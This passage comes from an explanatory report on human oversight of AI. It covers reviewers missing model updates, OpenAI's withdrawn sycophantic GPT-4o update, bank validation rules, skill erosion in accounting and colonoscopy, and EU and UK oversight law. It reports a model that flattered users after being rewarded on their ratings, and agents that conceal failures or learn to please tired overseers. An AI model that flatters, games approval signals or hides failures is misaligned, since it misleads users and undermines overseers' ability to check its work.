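Here $D$ equals the new model's loss on a case if the old model got that case right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses $\lambda_c$, and a larger value penalizes new errors more heavily. In their tests, some extra compatibility barely reduced accuracy, but a high degree of compatibility reduced it considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users and got a better trade-off on average, but among six types of user in one dataset the gain ranged from about 4 to about 60 per cent.

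### Can reviewers tell that something has changed?

A loan officer could start to relearn the model's errors as soon as she noticed an update. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice. The researchers asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using facial recognition software. Each person did eight searches, and behind the scenes the researchers randomly assigned each search to a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021.

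After each search from the second onwards, participants said whether the model had changed since the last one. They were right 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They reported a change in 57 per cent of cases where there had been one and 62 per cent where there had not. The two models differed visibly, with the old one returning an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20.

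Participants had only a few minutes' experience of either model, so someone who had used one of them daily for a year might do better. The researchers also studied ten regular users of a website for identifying such photographs. These users knew which model was which and could switch between them. Most preferred the new one, but they gave contradictory explanations of how the two differed. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time to return results. Reviewers therefore need to know where a system's errors now are, as well as that it has changed.

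The better model also improved people's results less than its accuracy would suggest. Participants found 63 per cent of the correct matches among its results, compared with 56 per cent for the old model, and were no better at avoiding false ones. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, which is a little harsh because their measure leaves out the matches that the software failed to retrieve. In tests, the new model retrieved 76 per cent of all correct matches, compared with 54 per cent for the old one. Multiplying each model's retrieval rate by the participants' rate suggests that people and software together found roughly 48 per cent of all correct matches with the new model, up from 30 per cent with the old.

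People tend to assume that a newer version of a system is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and gets one diagnosis, then enters identical symptoms for another patient a month later and gets a different one. The second diagnosis comes from the newer version, but that doesn't guarantee it is right. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for identical symptoms on the same day if each has retrained its copy of the system on its own patients. Software could show why its answer has changed, or suppliers could publish a report with each update, but Hatherley finds that all the available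 remedies have serious limits.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Commercial AI systems can change several times a year. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within a year of its launch in May 2024. The updates changed the model's personality and helpfulness but kept the same product name. One of them went wrong, and the company's account of it is unusually frank.

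The GPT‑4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. It ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, most of which looked good, and tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. No automated test measured sycophancy, so they had no figures to support their concerns.

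The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people felt uneasy about it. It went ahead, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The testers were right, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, ignoring them was more reasonable than it now looks. Relying on users' approval is harder to defend, because a model that flatters people will please them in a short trial. The trial therefore could not reveal this fault, and the fault may have improved the model's results. The mutual fund in the flash crash had likewise relied on a measure that its own actions pushed up.

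OpenAI had also combined several training changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An organisation that approves each small change separately can miss a fault that appears only when the changes are combined.

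OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A business using ChatGPT in its work would thus have had its system changed at least twice within a week without asking for either change. It would also have had little notice of the first, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently.

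OpenAI has since promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to describe the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

### Approval as a repeated duty

#### Model risk in US banks

In 2011, US bank regulators had already addressed how to give such experts more weight. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Those people need incentives, competence and influence. OpenAI's testers evidently had the competence but lacked the influence on this occasion.

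The guidance treated approval as something a bank had to renew. A bank was to validate a model before first using it and again after any material change, and to review every model "at least annually" even if nothing had changed. The work generally fell to people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. When developers or users did some of it, an independent person had to check their work.

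Two of its recommendations directly concern reviewers. One is to track overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's output. If loan officers often override a model, or if their overrides consistently improve its results, the model probably needs revision. A bank loses this information about the model if managers discourage overrides, as some managers did in the Polish employment offices.

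The other is to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. In the guidance, this comparison is meant to test whether the new version is better. A bank could use the same results to calculate Bansal's compatibility score and give officers a list of the kinds of application on which the new version has started to fail. Without a step like this, the validation team may know exactly where the model has changed while the people who check its decisions do not.

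Supervisors' findings about individual banks are confidential, so it is hard to know how well banks followed the guidance. One sensible measure, which the guidance suggested, is how often validation has led a bank to change a model or its use. At U.S. Bank, the manager of the alert software was still writing its validation himself two years after the guidance came out.

In October 2025 the OCC loosened the schedule for smaller banks, telling community banks in *Model Risk Management* (2025) that they could decide how often to validate their models according to their own risks. On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew separate guidance on credit-scoring models and on the models that banks use to detect money laundering (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

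The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and still calls for banks to validate most models before use. But it no longer sets a minimum interval for review, so how often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, the extent of any changes and other practical matters. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

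Dropping the yearly review makes some sense. A fixed schedule suits a model that changes every few years, but a system that changes five times a year needs a check at each change. Unlike updates, however, dataset shift and many new uses develop gradually and have no specific date, so a bank that waits for an event to prompt a review may wait indefinitely. The new guidance relies on continuous monitoring to catch these gradual changes. That can work well if somebody has decided beforehand how much deterioration is too much, and if the true outcomes are known soon enough to measure it.

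The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing to include. As a result, the systems that change most often have no specific instructions on revalidation. Banks still have to govern these systems under their general risk management, and the regulators plan to request information about how banks use them. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the omission doesn't necessarily mean regulators are stepping back, because any fixed framework would soon be out of date.

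Even the first approval of an AI agent is incomplete. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a programme in which Britain's FCA looks for gaps in how firms test AI in live markets. One difficulty the programme has identified is that an agent can carry out a task in more ways than anybody can test beforehand. Firms often respond by relying on human control, which the article describes as a limited way to verify everything an agent might do.

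#### Trading, medicine and the AI Act

The EU kept a fixed interval for algorithmic trading. Rules that accompany MiFID II require firms to assess their systems and controls every year. Risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) examine it, and senior management approves it. Firms must also test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Britain retained these rules after leaving the EU, so they applied to Citigroup's London broker when it left a threshold for suspending trades unreviewed for more than two years. A firm can evidently go through a yearly assessment without reviewing every important setting.

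The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of AI medical devices to agree on some changes with it in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan requires a new application. Like trading limits, these plans depend on how well people foresee what will be needed. The manufacturer also runs the tests itself, so a plan that defines a pass vaguely would be of little use. Congress wrote these plans into law only at the end of 2022, and there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

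The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. The supplier of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, but a system that keeps learning can change in ways the supplier specified at the first assessment without needing a new one. In many areas, including lending, the supplier does this assessment itself. A bank that uses the system must also monitor it and report serious problems to the supplier. This duty is separate from the Act's article on human oversight, and it is too recent for anyone to know how well companies will carry it out.

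### Would checking every change delay repairs?

Banks have complained that validation delays useful software. In a submission to the White House, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, supported the principles of the 2011 guidance but argued that following it could delay even the lowest-risk AI models. It called independent review "increasingly burdensome" as the number of models grows, and pointed out that competitors without a banking licence face less scrutiny. The association has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and its discussion of validation contains no figures for how long the delays last. But the objection is a serious one, particularly when the change is a repair, because customers continue to suffer from the faulty version while the bank tests the corrected one.

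A bank can estimate whether testing an update is worth the delay. Suppose its software handles 10,000 applications a day and gets 200 of them wrong, and an update should reduce that to 150. If the update works as expected, spending 20 days testing it exposes customers to 1,000 avoidable errors. But if the update is faulty and makes 400 errors a day, and nobody would notice for 60 days without a test, skipping the test would cause 12,000 extra errors. If all errors are equally serious and the test reliably finds the fault, testing is worthwhile when more than about 1 update in 13 is faulty.

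If the test took two days instead of twenty, waiting would add only 100 errors, and testing would be worthwhile even if just 1 update in 120 were faulty. Faster detection after release weakens the case for testing. If the bank could spot a bad update within three days and restore the old version, a faulty release would cause 600 extra errors, and the twenty-day test would make sense only if more than six in ten updates were faulty.

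OpenAI detected and began to withdraw its update about that quickly, but it had hundreds of millions of users who could see the fault. A loan applicant who is refused can't tell that the software was wrong, so a bank has a much weaker case for releasing first and checking later. Some harm also remains after a withdrawal, because restoring an old lending model doesn't help a family that has already lost a house purchase because of the new one.

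Haste can also make the original fault worse, as it did when Knight's technologists tried to repair a live system.

Much of the delay may come from suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that banks, especially smaller ones, struggle to get information from large AI companies about how they developed and tested a model. Without that information, a bank can't easily tell whether an update is trivial or needs a full validation. The association suggests that regulators examine important suppliers directly and deal with any weaknesses on behalf of the whole industry. This is a good suggestion for faults in the model itself, since every bank using it would otherwise have to look for the same ones. Each bank would still have to check how the model performs on its own customers.

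In urgent cases, under the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other regulators, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank could use a repaired version only for small loans at first, while officers examine far more of its decisions than usual. The officers know least about a new version's errors in its first weeks, and reviewing more cases would help them learn.

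## Do reviewers keep the skill to judge the machine's work?

Loan officers can learn a new version's errors by examining more of its decisions, but only if they can still tell a sound loan from an unsound one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why industrial plant operators lose this kind of ability once a machine does the work, and researchers still build on the article.

### Bainbridge's argument

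Bainbridge argued that engineers who design an automatic system may regard the human operator as slow and unreliable, and so automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly, in very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience.

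Operators of manual plants might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and needs more skill than on an ordinary day because something has usually gone wrong.

Monitoring is hard too, because people cannot watch for rare faults for long, as Mackworth's experiments had shown. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. Engineers install an automatic system because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since human judgement that was not good enough to run the plant is unlikely to be good enough to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept.

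The loss of skill can stay hidden for a generation. Many of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later operators would never have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

Her article is an argument supported by research on plant operators and pilots, and it gives no estimate of how quickly people lose a skill. Some of it applies poorly to offices, since a loan officer has no physical skill to lose and seldom has to act within seconds. The part about knowledge applies better there, and researchers have since looked for the effects it describes in accounting and medicine.

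### Seven years of correct tax reports

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Part of its work was tracking clients' buildings, machinery and other long-lived assets, which lose value over time. The country's tax and accounting rules treat this loss, called depreciation, differently. Accountants have to track the difference, or it can build up over the years into a mismatch that is hard to trace.

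In 2008 the firm adopted software that did all this and produced finished tax reports. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, so their job was now to review them. But the software was so reliable that they sent its reports to the tax agency with little or no examination. When the agency had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the software suggested. The software could explain its calculations, but staff rarely used that function. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but it did not test whether the others had learned anything.

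In 2015 managers replaced the software because they wanted to run everything on one central system, which had no functions for this work. The employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had done this automatically and staff had not known that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to correct the figures.

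It took effort for the accountants to regain their skills. The firm made training compulsory, ran workshops on sample cases and had them write manuals. They also studied spreadsheets from the old software to work out how it had made its calculations. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving.

The study covers one firm, and the researchers began their interviews only after the software had gone. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills beforehand. The software also worked correctly, so the case cannot show how many of its errors the accountants would have missed. But their own balance sheets lacked an entry, and outsiders noticed the omission before they did.

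One of the researchers reported in an article for Stuff that the firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. The manager may be right about the benefit, since the software spared the firm seven years of laborious work. But the firm chose when to remove it, and a sudden failure or a faulty update would have come without warning.

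### Colonoscopies without the AI

Medicine offers a more direct measure of skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated how doctors who regularly use such software perform without it.

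Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent when working without it afterwards.

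The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers allowed for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but doctors found only about one for every 16 examinations, too few to reveal a modest decline.

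The doctors more likely changed how they searched the screen than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma, since they had more than 27 years' experience on average and only three months had passed. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the study, cited research in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the image when AI was on. They suspected that doctors were waiting for the software's marks. According to Scientific American, the study's researchers say that continuous exposure to such tools can make doctors less motivated and less focused. Habits like these might reverse much faster than a loss of knowledge.

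#### Later studies found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

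| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the improvement almost disappeared.

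This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The study was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline that affected only smaller ones.

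Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. But doctors in a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues also worked with and without AI during the same period, and they did not get worse. That study, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

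*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a preliminary signal that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Budzyń and colleagues have said they designed the study to generate hypotheses. A large and permanent loss of skill now looks unlikely for this task, but a temporary one remains possible. If doctors do lose skill temporarily, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group would be performing below their usual standard.

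### People who never learned the work

The Polish doctors and the most experienced accountant had a skill to lose, but two of the other accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived. They could handle ordinary cases but had never learned the finer points, which people pick up mainly by doing the work. One recalled losing interest during internal training because the software already took care of everything.

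When a firm tries to rebuild its reviewers' skill, it matters whether they ever had it. Reviewers who have lost a skill can refresh it and may notice that something is missing, but those who never had it may not realise there is anything to learn. Software can also make such reviewers more confident. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) cite a case study by Dowling and Leech in which new auditors felt that they knew far more with their firm's support system than they would have without it.

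Junior loan officers at a bank assess simple applications, and after a few years of this work they become experienced officers. If software takes over the simple applications, the bank saves money at once but may not notice the lost training for years. Suppose one in ten officers leaves each year and every replacement has always worked with the software. After seven years, fewer than half of the officers would have assessed loans unaided. The rest would have to catch the software's errors without having done the work themselves. Accounting Today's *AI raising concerns of skill erosion in entry level* quotes a consultant, Joy Taylor, who has the same worry about accountants who have never done the work that AI does for them.

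AI can also help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors did. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so the result is tentative. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the AI was on but showed no lasting gain, although each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies and was past the earliest stage of learning.

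Users of the accounting firm's software could have learned from it from the beginning, because it included explanations of its calculations. They ignored the explanations for seven years, then studied the software's old spreadsheets closely once they had to do the work themselves. Evidently, they needed a reason to learn as well as access to the explanations.

### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

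Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can follow, so the user starts approving its work without examining it closely. Users who stop thinking the work through get worse at judging it and approve it even more readily. If the developer trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, which makes careful oversight even harder.

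The evidence is much stronger for the first part of this argument than for the rest.

| Step | Evidence about AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop examining the work closely | A study of experienced developers, and users' own accounts | Research on automation bias |
| They lose touch with the work | The same study of developers | Research on operators of older automation |
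| Their skills decline | No measurements of skill over time | Studies of chatbots and older automation |
| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Agents sometimes conceal failures | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them |

Dhanorkar and colleagues' study of developers is the most direct evidence. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also became mentally distant from the code they had to review. This is good evidence that people check agents less thoroughly than they should, but it does not establish that they had become less able to check.

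Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence for a decline in ability mainly from other technologies. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people while they were using a language model to write essays. But a measurement taken during use cannot show whether people have become less able to write without the tool.

The last step is a prediction, and they call the feedback loop "potential". The nearest precedent is OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which followed a change that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. Those users were rating a chatbot rather than overseeing an agent's actions, but the case makes the mechanism more plausible.

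Two of the three colonoscopy studies found no loss of skill, possibly because the doctors still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves, while the AI only added marks to the screen. The accountants had handed nearly the whole task to software, and they lost far more skill. An agent that writes an entire program is closer to the accounting software. If skill depends on how much of the work people still do, overseeing agents could erode it more than using AI in colonoscopy. Two occupations are too few to establish this, and nobody has yet tested people who oversee agents in the same way.

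Mitchell and colleagues also consider whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and that many users already report difficulty staying engaged. The distinction between search engines and agents is convincing. The users' reports are weaker evidence, since people are poor judges of their own oversight. In Yan's experiment, even the participants who let the most overreach through felt in control.

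### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars do not miss. They consider the loss of a skill harmful when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter, call what happened in the Polish study "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort watching every frame and more on bringing the whole bowel wall into view or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. That standard is sensible, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so it cannot show that they reallocated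 their skills rather than lost some.

There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject remains valuable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in that particular task, and judged whether the user had achieved what they wanted. A success counted as verified if there was also firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests.

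Novices achieved verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of these troubled sessions, while everyone else gave up on 5 to 7 per cent. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent.

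These results depend partly on how Claude rated people's expertise. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so the rating may reflect how well the session went. Anthropic also could not see whether the work proved useful afterwards, and a session with a serious error that nobody noticed could have counted as a success. The findings suggest that expertise is valuable, and it may help people fix a session that is going wrong, but they do not show whether people keep that expertise while agents do their work.

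### Doing the task and recognising a bad result

Reviewers have to recognise bad results more often than they have to produce good ones, and people can sometimes recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She can still tell Claude exactly which rules a program must follow to reconcile a set of accounts, and notice the unusual case that it gets wrong, because she knows how to reconcile accounts herself.

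Recognizing an error therefore depends on having something to compare the result with. The Citigroup trader noticed the mistaken sale because the risk report did not show the figure the trader expected. With a test, a clear rule or a known outcome to compare against, even a reviewer who is out of practice may do well. Without one, the reviewer has to work out roughly what the answer should be, which is a large part of doing the task. The accounting firm's missing entry was this sort of error, because only someone who knew the procedure would have expected the entry to be there.

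In colonoscopy, checking the AI's work takes almost the same skill as working without it. A doctor adds most by finding growths the AI has failed to mark, which requires the same kind of visual search as an examination without AI. If the Polish decline is real, it also makes doctors less able to check the software.

Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had training in AI literacy. Bainbridge had similar doubts about training people only to recognise faults. Research she cited found that this did not prepare operators for unknown faults or teach them what to do about the faults they found.

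Even a reviewer who has kept all her skills may be unable to judge a system that is better than she is. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74 per cent on diagnostic cases without AI and 76 per cent with access to GPT-4, an older model that scored 92 per cent by itself. The doctors may have gained so little because they could not tell when to prefer the model's answer to their own, which is close to the task that Bainbridge considered impossible.

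None of these studies tested the same people over time on both doing a task and recognising a bad result. A bank could do this by regularly giving its officers some applications with no recommendation and others with a wrong one. If their own assessments got worse but they kept catching the wrong recommendations, the bank might decide to accept the loss. If they also began to miss the wrong recommendations, it would know that its officers needed to start assessing some loans themselves again.

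## Do rules that require a human reviewer produce real review?

The main European and British rules on human oversight specify when a person must take part in a decision and what powers and training that person needs. They do not require a bank to test its officers in this way, and none sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The Act classes software that screens job applicants or judges whether a borrower is creditworthy as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, reject or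 reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must ensure that its overseers are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although other laws can waive this for police and border work. The second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 9 per cent get past both. That share could be as high as 30 per cent if they are fooled by the same resemblances.

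Organisations do not have to comply with any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and lending from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, only days before they were due to start. It also delayed those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delays were partly because the technical standards for complying were late. A system already in use on the new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs lending software in 2027 may therefore have a legal reason to avoid improving it.

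#### The EU's data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

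The word "solely" lets companies avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that lenders made the decisions. Lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so they could not have explained it to her either.

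The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

Considering the score's influence is better than asking whether a person was formally present. But a careful officer would also follow a very accurate score in almost all cases, so her rate of agreement cannot distinguish her from a colleague who never opens the file. Similarly, the approval rate of Claude Code's users could not show whether they read the prompts. The Court was answering a question about SCHUFA's score, so it did not examine what bank staff did when they received one.

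The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated whenever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating.

#### The British test

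Britain has loosened its version of the law. Since 5 February 2026, companies may let software make most kinds of significant decision by itself if they provide safeguards, such as a right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The safeguards apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive information such as health data.

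The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what makes human involvement "meaningful". A reviewer has to assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the result. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part. The regulator promised final guidance for summer 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected before 2027.

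The bank in the earlier example receives 10,000 applications a day, and its ten officers can properly examine 400 of them. Under the draft guidance, those 400 decisions could count as having meaningful human involvement, and the other 9,600 would need the safeguards. If the officers signed all 10,000 at under 29 seconds each, the bank would probably fail the test for all of them.

In Britain the bank could admit that software makes the 9,600 decisions. In the EU it would have to qualify for an exception or maintain that a person had decided. The British rule therefore weakens one motive for nominal review, but it does so by letting software make more decisions alone. Some of the motive remains, because a British bank that claims human involvement still avoids having to provide the safeguards.

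British organisations seem to apply the test unevenly. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the regulator also found a need for more consistent human involvement in automated hiring when it spoke to employers.

### Green's case against oversight rules

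Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

He began by surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". Langer and colleagues note that countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have rules of this general kind.

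All these policies depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively. Green calls this "an uninterrogated assumption", in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, and argues from experiments that it is false. People follow bad advice because it comes from a machine, and when they do override the machine, they often do so in the wrong cases. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not reliably help.

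If people cannot do what the policies ask, adding a human overseer leaves an algorithm about as flawed as before, though it looks safer. Green concludes that the policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem legitimate and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility for the results. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

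#### How well does the evidence support him?

Much of the evidence supports Green's claim about people's abilities. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on tools that help people interpret a system's output.

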